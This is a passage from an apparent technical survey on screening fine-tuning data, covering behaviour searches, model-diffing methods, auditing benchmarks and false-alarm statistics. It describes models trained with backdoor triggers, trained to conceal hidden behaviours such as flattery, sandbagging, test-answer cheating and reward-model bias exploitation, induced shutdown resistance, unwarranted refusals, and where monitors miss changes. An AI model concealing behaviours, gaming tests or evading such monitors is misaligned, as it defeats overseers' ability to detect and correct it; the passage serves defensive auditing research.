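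The researchers searched for five ordinary behaviours in situations where they were inappropriate, such as writing code nobody requested or contradicting a user who is right. Asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." In the searches for unwarranted refusals, all 75 final prompts produced one in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but only 1% did in Opus 4.5. These figures measure the search's success, not how often users encounter the problem. The researchers also rephrased 45 of the best prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. In most of the searches, the failure appeared in tens of percent of the answers, only slightly less often than with the original wording, so it did not depend on one particular phrasing.

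The researchers traced several of Tulu 3's failures to its training data, which is public. The model sometimes wrote code in response to formal language. One formal word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The data contains about 250 examples that correct a false claim, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the model had apparently learned to reject any claim phrased that way. When the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples, or added examples with true claims, the models made this mistake less often.

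This suggests that a developer could choose prompts for a pilot run by extracting attributes from the dataset under test and combining them in new ways. For the poisoned fish recipes, this might well produce a question from somebody bored on a fishing trip, which a general set of prompts would almost certainly lack.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue from Transluce, is the largest collection of search results so far. It lists more than 1,300 patterns of strange or harmful behaviour in six open models, with over 175,000 transcripts. One of its two search methods gradually changes prompts to bring out a behaviour and requires access to the model's internals, while the other generates and tests prompts in bulk. In one transcript, a user who had spent three hours scrubbing the kitchen floor asked for a good grout cleaner, and the model Inkling recommended one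 and then proposed "a slow, intimate session". In another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Some behaviours appear in about 1% of answers to the prompt, and others in nearly all of them.

Both SURF and WeirdChat depend on rubrics, so somebody has to describe the kind of failure first. Rubrics also have gaps that a search will find. An early judge for WeirdChat counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as advice to self-harm, and people had to review transcripts over several rounds to correct such errors. Abstractive red-teaming, a related method from Anthropic's fellows programme, starts from 12 written principles of good character. It searches for categories of innocent questions that lead a model to break these principles, and found sexist names for courses and enthusiastic recommendations of contraband.

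SURF's loop would also work without a rubric. A developer could score each prompt by how much the pilot's answer differs from the control's, and the search would then concentrate on the attributes where the training data changed the model most. Pope and colleagues suggest something similar as future work. Formatting differences would probably dominate this search too, so the judge would need instructions to ignore length and layout, but it could then miss side effects that are themselves changes in length or layout.

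## Reading the change from inside the model

Comparing answers fails if none of the prompts brings out the change, but the change may still be measurable inside the model, even when the model processes unrelated text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text begins "The committee met on". The original model gives "Tuesday" a logit of 14, far above any other word, and "chocolate" a logit of −2. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "chocolate" to 1, the word's probability rises from about 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 440,000. That is still too rare to notice in sampled answers, but anyone with access to the logits can measure the increase. If it recurs in thousands of unrelated sentences, the training probably had something to do with chocolate.

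Researchers mostly test such methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. They usually assume that the auditor cannot see the training data, so discovering that the data was about cakes, for example, counts as a success. A developer screening a dataset of cake recipes already knows the topic and wants to find out what else the model learned from them.

### The average shift on unrelated text

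Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They give both models the opening tokens of 10,000 random web texts and record the activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five positions $j$, they average the difference over the $N$ texts:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right)$$

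The texts cover many subjects, so shifts that depend on the subject largely cancel out, leaving the shift that fine-tuning causes regardless of subject.

To find out what this vector means, the researchers first turn it into words with a technique called Patchscope. They write a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, then insert the vector, suitably scaled, into the activations at the prompt's last token. The model's most likely next tokens show which words the vector resembles. The researchers also steer with the vector by adding $\alpha\bar{\delta}_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers ordinary requests. They make $\alpha$ as large as they can before the text stops making sense.

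Both techniques worked on a Qwen 2.5 7B student that had picked up a preference for cats from training on strings of numbers. The ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced "a cozy cat coffee". In a model trained on risky financial advice, the same request produced "Triple the risk to make returns?"

To measure how much this helps an auditor, the researchers gave the decoded tokens and steered answers to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each of 33 model organisms had learned. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 (nothing right) to 5.

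| What the agent had | Questions it could ask both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the misaligned models, the agent could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the subject of the training data, which a developer already knows. When the agent could not question the models, it reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour for only three of the six misaligned ones.

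### Are the test models too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the data slightly better by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values, but only along the direction of the shift:

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{after}} + \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}\left(h^{\text{before}} - h^{\text{after}}\right)$$

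After the reset, all three tested models predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary web text better. This is what one would expect from overfitting.

More varied data should then weaken the shift, and it did. Adding as few as 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade was never above 2. This was partly because the models learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. This is a problem for screening because a company's fine-tuning data is usually a mixture.

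Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues reported in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) that mixing is only part of the explanation. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method altered part of the preference data from OLMo's original training and repeated that stage, so the quirk came from a small part of a large, varied dataset, as a side effect of a company's training might.

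How easily the researchers could read a quirk depended heavily on how the model had learned it. One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Averaged over all seven methods, the oracles led to the right quirk 41% of the time, but the rate was 11% for quirks learned from the altered preference data and 16% for quirks that student models had learned from the answers of a trained model from another family.

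Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the oracles' accuracy. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of quirk and unrelated data, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and barely changed in four. This conflicts with the earlier result, perhaps because mixing also weakened the false facts in that experiment, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant. Their models are small, and none of the quirks is dangerous.

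Real datasets often meet both of the conditions that made quirks hard to read: a side effect may come from a small part of the data, and other language models may have written the answers. So if a developer trains a pilot on the full mixture and finds nothing in its activations, that is weak evidence that nothing changed. Unlike an outside auditor, the developer can also split the data by source or subject and train a pilot on each part. This narrower training should make each part's effect easier to read, because of the same overfitting that makes the test models unrealistic. The pilot on the full mixture is still needed, because some effects are much stronger there.

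### Counting the tokens that training favours

*Diff Mining*, published in August 2026, uses logits instead of activations. For a stretch of text $x$ and each token $v$ in the vocabulary, it computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

At position $t$ of text $n$, the method keeps the set $S^{(n,t)}$ of the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token makes it into these sets,

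$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[v \in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

and lists the tokens with the highest counts. The recommended settings are 1,000 web texts, the first 30 positions of each, and $K = 100$. If the 100 tokens were a random choice from a vocabulary of 150,000, each token would appear at about 0.07% of positions. In the cat-loving student, "cats" came first, at 11.7%.

Logit-difference amplification uses the same difference to generate text, so it reveals a word only if the word becomes likely before the text turns into nonsense. Diff Mining generates no text and can pick up words that remain very improbable.

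The method also works better than ADL on mixed data. On a small Qwen model trained on false facts about cakes, it found more relevant tokens at every mixing ratio, up to two parts web text to one part cake documents. An agent with these tokens also described the training better. But this comparison covered one model and one subject, and it decoded ADL's vector without Patchscope, a version of ADL that Minder and colleagues had found to be weaker.

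A harder test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about the biases of reward models, the models that grade answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model had learned to act on these biases and, through further training, to hide that it did. A single pass over English web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (one bias concerns that programming language), and "atomic" with the names of several metals (another concerns quoting atomic numbers). The top token, "AI", appeared at 61% of positions and was a clue to the biases' common theme.

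The researchers already knew the biases when they matched tokens to them, so the result looks better than it would to an auditor who did not. The list also contains "XYZ", "for", "to" and several digits. From "chocolate" alone, an auditor might guess that the data included recipes, but would be unlikely to guess that the model adds chocolate to dishes to please a grader. The tokens are more useful for choosing which prompts to try when comparing the two models' answers. The results also depend on the text used. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which relate to a bias in Spanish answers that the English text had not revealed.

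When training changes several things at once, a single list jumbles them together. The researchers therefore put the largest logit increases in a matrix $M$, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximate it as

$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each group is present at each position. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, is a standard way to find the topics in a collection of documents. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, it gave one group of baking words in English and Chinese and another about code, with a stray "Cake" in it. A further group was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, from the headings of the synthetic documents.

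Some results would be false alarms. Adding web text to the training data often made pornographic words more likely. The researchers suggest that the model's earlier chat training had suppressed these words, and that any broad training on web text brings them back. A control run on ordinary web text would probably show the same rise. The method can also miss changes, because it counts only tokens that became more likely. If a model stops using certain words of caution, they will not appear on the list unless someone also counts the tokens whose likelihood fell the most.

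### Concepts that only one model has

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models' activations together. For a given token, each feature $i$ has a single strength $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$a_{\text{before}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, v_i^{\text{before}}, \qquad a_{\text{after}} \approx \sum_i f_i\, v_i^{\text{after}}$$

If $v_i^{\text{before}}$ is close to zero and $v_i^{\text{after}}$ is not, the feature may stand for a concept that the training added.

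Crosscoders can also compare models from different developers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They then steered with the features that seemed relevant to behaviour, to check that these features affected it. A developer with many pilot models would struggle to repeat training on this scale for each one, and *Diff Mining* calls such methods computationally prohibitive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a crosscoder variant for narrow fine-tuning.

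### The main directions of the weight change

An SAE or crosscoder can learn only concepts that occur often enough in the text used to train it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites a test in which an SAE's score for recognising a concept fell from 0.70 to 0.24 (out of 1) when the share of examples containing the concept dropped from half to 1%. The paper therefore starts from the weights, which training changes regardless of which text an auditor later chooses.

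Let $\Delta W$ be the change in one of the model's parameter matrices. A singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple terms, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Term $i$ multiplies the input activations' component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of $u_i$ to the output. If the first few terms are much larger than the rest, the training acted mainly along a few directions.

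Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 largest directions $u_i$ from each of two matrices in every layer. They run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest alignment between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags a new conversation if it falls outside this range in any direction, then widens the range to include it. If the first $n$ conversations all come from the same source, the last of them has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new high or low in any one direction. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% after 256,000 conversations.

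They tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which make the models comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained the trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. The monitor could likewise miss a side effect that appears in ordinary conversations, because the effect would become part of the normal range.

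For open-ended auditing, the researchers examined the extremes of that range. They ran OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million transcripts, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the ten highest and ten lowest transcripts for each direction had in common. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

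Most of the findings concern subjects and formats, such as step-by-step mathematics or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The finding closest to a disposition was a set of directions for Chinese political essays in Qwen, a model that does tend to reflect the Chinese government's positions. The number of directions is also a poor guide to what is in the data. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but the keyword search found no direction for it, while Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% and produced three. The method can reveal only behaviour that occurs in the million transcripts, so it still depends on the choice of text.

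### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on the same 56 models, all copies of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Half learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it, and the other half from 3,000 chat transcripts that show it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method.

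An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines each model and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only a chat interface and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has the model continue raw text outside the chat format from varied openings written by another language model. With this tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because those models wrote more documents of the same kind. Its success rate on models that had learned from transcripts was about 31%, inferred from the published averages.

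Tools that read the model's activations did less well, and SAE features provided little benefit overall, partly because the agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE features that surfaced were for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. These tools also had no access to the original model, so they could not identify what was new.

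Rank truncation starts from the original model's weights and adds only the largest term of each weight change, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$. The resulting model is then asked about its habits. In a test on the 56 models, GPT-5 read each model's answers to 15 such questions and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right for 85–98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18–38% of those trained on transcripts. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a form of logit-difference amplification performs about as well as truncation.

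Truncation may work because the largest term contains the behaviour and the smaller ones contain the training to conceal it. This is speculative, although the first term does dominate. A common measure of how many terms matter is the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

which is 1 if there is only one term. In these models it was mostly between 1 and 2. The large gap between the two kinds of training has a simpler explanation. Even before the training to conceal, the models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour 59% of the time, and those trained on transcripts about 10% of the time. A model that has read descriptions of its behaviour can repeat them.

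The lower figures are the relevant ones for screening, because fine-tuning data usually shows behaviour without describing it. If the explanation about concealment is right, truncation would also be of little use to a developer, because an ordinary pilot model has not learned to conceal anything. The method also did poorly when a model had many traits at once. On the model with 52 biases, keeping one term revealed none of them, and keeping two or three terms revealed only three biases.

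### Training a model to describe its own change

All these methods leave someone to interpret tokens, transcripts or odd answers. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead trained models to describe their own fine-tuning in words. They fine-tuned a model $M$ thousands of times, giving each version $M_i$ a different favourite topic $y_i$. They then trained an adapter $A$, a small set of extra parameters that fits all the versions, to make each one name its topic in answer to a fixed question $q$:

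$$\min_A\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

Here $M_i \oplus A$ is version $i$ with the adapter attached. Only the adapter changes during this training, so one can later attach it to a version that was not used in training.

Each of 100 new versions of Qwen3-4B mentioned its topic, such as basketball, only if the prompt began with a code containing the right three digits. When asked to name their topics with the adapter attached, the versions gave answers with an average similarity score of 4.76 out of 5. Without the adapter, their answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

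But the adapter had learned to report only one kind of change. It scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story instead of a topic. The researchers also could not train an adapter to report the secret digits. It got none of 100 right for any of the five base models they tried. They suspect that this is harder because a model can recognise a trigger without being able to reconstruct it, much as a computer can check a password without storing it in readable form.

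In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a wider range of behaviours. They trained the adapter used in most of their tests on about 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, in six categories that include harmful role-play, rare quirks, and behaviours with a trigger. They then trained it on preference pairs that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time. They report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be only one percentage point.

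One of the other tests is especially relevant to screening because an auditor who reads the training data may find nothing wrong. The researchers trained nine models to answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted answers, using data in which every example is either harmless or encrypted. A language model then used the adapter's reports to make five guesses about each model. In 58% of runs, one of the guesses was that the model complies with harmful requests, although the reports never mentioned the encryption.

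The model with 52 biases reported 16 of them with the adapter and only two without it. Its reports never identified the biases' common purpose, which was to please reward models, though the tokens from Diff Mining at least hinted at it.

The cost is reasonable for a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model. Making hundreds of training models is expensive, but applying the finished adapter to a new pilot takes only a few questions. A larger problem is that the adapter has its own list, the behaviours it learned to report. When Shenoy and colleagues attached adapters to models that had none of these behaviours, the models often claimed some of them anyway. With one adapter, two models that did sandbag claimed to do so in 33% of answers, and AuditBench models that did not sandbag claimed it in 16%. Adding harmless role-play to the training set made another adapter less likely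 to report harmful behaviour that was present. A developer should therefore attach the same adapter to several control runs and take a report seriously only if it is clearly more common in the pilot.

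## Keeping false alarms tolerable

An open-ended screen can raise any number of alarms about a dataset, whereas a screen for three named traits can raise at most three. Almost any training changes something, and an open-ended screen may report every change. When Ye and colleagues retrained on surprising datasets, most of those datasets induced more than one of the 18 behaviours tested, and a screen that could describe any behaviour would presumably have found more. Each extra hypothesis also adds a chance of mistaking noise for a change.

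### When harmful data is rare

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company screens 1,000 datasets and 10 of them are harmful. The screen catches 80% of the harmful datasets and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 8 harmful datasets and about 50 harmless ones. Of these 58 alarms, only 14% are true. In general,

$$\text{share of true alarms} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

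where $r$ is the share of datasets that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful datasets that the screen catches, and $f$ the share of harmless datasets that it flags. When harm is rare, lowering $f$ helps more than raising $s$. Catching all 10 harmful datasets would raise the share of true alarms only to 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 24%. A developer also rarely knows $r$. If only one dataset in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be true.

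The company can run a second test on the 58 flagged datasets. If this test confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 12 datasets remain flagged, and about 7 of them (59%) are harmful.

This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors, so that the second test is no more likely to flag a harmless dataset that the first one flagged than any other harmless dataset. That is often untrue. For example, if both tests compare the pilot with controls trained on prose, both may flag a harmless dataset because it is full of bullet points. If the second test confirmed half of the false alarms, 32 datasets would remain and only 23% of them would be harmful. It therefore helps to use a second test that works differently from the first, such as comparing answers when the first test gives a high drift score.

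### Testing many hypotheses at once

The 5% in the example is the false-alarm rate for a whole dataset. An open-ended screen tests many hypotheses about each dataset, so each test needs a much lower rate. If nothing has changed and a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Goodfire's screen of the Dolci data had more than 400,000 combinations to test. At the 5% level, noise alone would produce about 20,000 findings.

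The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 400,000 tests, a finding passes only if noise would produce a result that extreme at most once in 8 million tries. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it also misses many weak effects that are real.

False-discovery-rate control is more lenient. It limits the share of reported findings that are false, on average, to some level $q$. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts from a p-value for each of $m$ hypotheses, which is the chance that noise alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

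$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

and reports the first $k$ hypotheses.

Suppose there are 100 hypotheses, $q$ is 10%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0024, 0.0038 and 0.012. Their limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. The fourth p-value is within its limit and the fifth is not. If no later p-value is within its limit, the procedure reports four findings. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would report only two. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or if they are dependent in some common ways.

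The threshold should come from repeated control runs, because a small p-value is only as informative as the comparison behind it. Ye and colleagues set their threshold at three standard deviations above the average of 40 controls. If scores followed a normal distribution, an ordinary dataset would exceed this threshold about 0.26% of the time for any one behaviour. (This is higher than the textbook figure of 0.13% because the average and standard deviation are estimated from the controls.) Over 18 independent behaviours, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 5%. With six controls instead of 40, it would be about 30%.

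Scores for rare behaviours don't follow a normal distribution, since most answers score zero and a few score high. The true false-alarm rate could be higher as a result, although also requiring at least three answers to show the behaviour gives some protection.

### New prompts and new training runs

A developer should not test a hypothesis on the same answers that suggested it. If an auditor looks through 100 independent differences that are all noise, the most striking one will have a p-value below 0.01 63% of the time. When tested on new prompts, as in Kempf and colleagues' last step, the same hypothesis has only a 5% chance of passing at the 5% level. The split-half check in Goodfire's screen is weaker because the screen uses both halves of the data to choose the hypotheses.

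New prompts don't protect against chance effects in a particular training run, such as those caused by the random order of the examples. These effects can change the model's answers to every prompt, so the developer has to train again to rule them out.

Requiring both runs to cross the same threshold would discard many real effects. When Ye and colleagues retrained, the scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.96. The datasets that failed the second time had a median first score of 0.089, compared with 0.103 for those that passed, so many of the failures were probably small effects close to the threshold. A developer could instead compare or average the effect sizes from the two runs.

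### False-alarm rates on ordinary data

Few published papers on screening report how often their methods flag ordinary fine-tuning data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) is one that does. It describes an auditor for catching customers who fine-tune a company's model to remove its safeguards. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data, query the model from before and after training, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt the benchmark to the data, for instance by putting the requests into a cipher that the data teaches. It then gives the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

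The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks, including insecure code, number strings from a misaligned teacher model, and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. They also used five harmless datasets: two of general assistant data, one on proteins, one in Kashmiri, and the insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times. With all its tools and an alarm threshold of 9, it raised an alarm in 56.2% of the audits of attacks and 1% of the audits of harmless fine-tunes. If these rates held for the 1,000 datasets in the earlier example, the agent would flag about 16, of which 5 or 6 would be harmful.

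The 1% false-alarm rate is a single audit out of 100, though. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with the same tools fell to 6.2%. The 100 audits also cover only five datasets. Even if none of the five had raised an alarm, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent would flag fewer than 45% of ordinary datasets, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$.

More tools did not always help. An agent that could read the data, question the models and adapt the benchmark detected 45.3% of the attacks without a false alarm. Once it also received automatic summaries of the whole dataset, it could no longer detect any without a false alarm. The summaries exposed the few harmful examples in the mostly harmless dataset, but scores for some of the harmless fine-tunes also rose.

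Pooling audits worked better. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each fine-tune with only the two basic tools, reading data and questioning models, then gave the ten assessments to another agent, which could investigate further. The detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Pooling is affordable because a single audit with these tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120.

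An alarm can also be correct for the wrong reason. One audit gave the model trained on number strings a risk score of 6, which would have counted as a success with a threshold of 6. The score was based partly on the fact that the model would continue lists such as "steal, lie, cheat, harm", but according to the audit's report, the original model did this too. On the benchmark, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers slightly less often than the original (4.33% against 5.33%).

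Other published rates treat something different as the harmless case:

| Screen | Harmless case | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan's weight monitor | Ordinary conversations with a changed model | Below 1% of conversations |
| Nghiem and colleagues' monitor for seven named traits | Safe checkpoints | 2.0% of checkpoints |
| Google DeepMind's diffing agent | A model compared with itself | Described as low |
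| Hu and colleagues' prompt search | Randomly chosen answer pairs | Almost no guesses of sycophancy or evil; other wrong guesses not counted |

A developer needs to know what share of ordinary datasets would raise at least one alarm, and none of these figures measures that. Ye and colleagues could have approximated it for auditors that only read the data by adding harmless datasets and a "none of the above" option. They left the option out because the auditors chose it too often in an early experiment. This suggests that such auditors may be more likely to miss real effects than to report false ones, at least when the data looks natural.

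### Real changes that do no harm

Some false alarms are spurious differences that disappear on new prompts or in a new training run. Others are real but harmless changes, such as more frequent use of bullet points. Confirmation tests don't remove this second kind, because with enough answers even a trivial change in formatting becomes statistically certain.

Some of the alarms that Egler and colleagues counted as false were about behavior that falls between harmless and harmful. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. A model trained on Alpaca, one of the two general collections, listed ways to destroy property when the auditor asked in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The original model decoded the same request and refused. The researchers had classed both datasets as benign, but a developer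 might well want to know about these changes.

Tests with planted traits can also count a correct alarm as false, because the data may have taught the model something else as well. Ye and colleagues looked at the auditors' multiple-choice answers that missed the target behaviour on 540 datasets. They found that 28% of these answers named another behaviour that the dataset had induced, compared with the 17% expected from random wrong answers. The difference came from two very common behaviours, resisting shutdown and endorsing delusions. Without credit for those two, the auditors' wrong answers named an induced behaviour no more often than chance.

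A developer can separate harmful changes from harmless ones by having a judge compare each confirmed change with a broad statement of how the model should behave. The developer can then review the most serious conflicts first. Egler and colleagues' instructions follow roughly this approach, covering whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its answers are specific enough to cause harm, whether it responds harmfully to innocent requests, and whether the problem extends beyond one subject. Minor inconsistencies score 3 or 4, and severe, systematic failures score 9 or 10.

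This does bring back a list, but it is a list of values rather than traits, and the screen uses it only after finding a change. Nobody has to foresee what form a violation will take. A judge who knows that the model should give users accurate information can object to a nineteenth-century persona that no one had thought of. The list does have to be broad enough to cover such cases. Egler and colleagues' questions concern harmful content, so the persona would probably score close to zero on their scale. With a broader list, the judge would catch the persona but would also have more reasons to object to harmless changes.

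The ranking will contain errors, especially if the judge sees only a one-sentence description. When Kempf and colleagues had findings rated for how interesting they were, the ratings varied with the wording, and severity ratings may too. Showing the judge several answers from both models and saying how often the change occurs would help. The developer can also review a random sample of the changes that the judge ranked low. If the sample contains 60 changes and all are harmless, the developer can be 95% confident, by the $3/p$ rule, that fewer than 5% of the low-ranked changes are harmful.

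### Estimating what the screen misses

No developer can measure the 80% detection rate in the earlier example, because nobody can test a screen on traits that nobody has imagined. This problem is common in statistics. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones, because a catalogue of observed types looks complete. Several methods give partial estimates.

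One way to test a screen is to hide traits from the people who design and run it. AuditBench provides models with hidden behaviours, but a fair test should also include models with nothing hidden. The results are imprecise unless there are many traits. For example, a screen that finds 16 out of 20 could have a true detection rate from 56% to 94%. The test also covers only traits that somebody thought to plant. Datasets that accidentally caused a side effect, such as the business training for Opus 4.7, would make a better test if the auditor did not already know the outcome, but few such cases are public.

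Another method uses the overlap between two independent screens. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching and marking some animals and then seeing how many of a later catch have marks. If one screen finds $n_1$ real side effects, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

When one screen finds 12 effects and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together the screens have found 16 different effects, so about 4 remain undetected.

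This estimate is too low if both screens miss the same effects. Suppose there are 30 side effects, of which 15 are easy to detect and 15 can't be detected by either screen. If each screen independently finds 80% of the easy ones, each finds 12, and about 10 of those are found by both. The estimated total is then about 15, which leaves out the half that neither screen can detect. Two screens that both have a language model read answers to ordinary chat prompts could easily have this problem.

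A related method needs only one screen and counts the findings that have turned up exactly once. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply it to software, where testers send in $n$ reports of defects and $s$ defects appear in only one report. The ratio $s/n$, known as the Good–Turing estimate, approximates the chance $U$ that the next report will concern a defect nobody has seen. If defect $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of reports, then on average

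$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{s}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n} = \mathbb{E}[U]$$

so the estimate is slightly too high. For an open-ended screen, 200 findings that include 30 effects seen only once would give an estimate of 15%.

The title's "upper bound" holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 0.293 and the true average was 0.277, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples. The method also depends on how the auditor groups its findings. If "praises the user" and "flatters the user" count as different effects, too many effects will appear only once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes this point about outputs that are paraphrases of each other. Grouping too broadly leaves too few effects that appear only once.

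$s/n$ estimates only what the same auditor would find next with the same kinds of prompts. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas want the reports to come from real users, so that the estimate covers what users will encounter, but a developer who screens data before release doesn't have those reports yet. If the estimate is low, more of the same searching is unlikely to find much, so there is good reason to try different prompts or a different method.

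### Forecasting rare failures

Once a screen has found and described a behaviour, the developer may want to know whether it will appear among millions of users even if it never appeared in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing it. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the behaviour, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score $\psi$ and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

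$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

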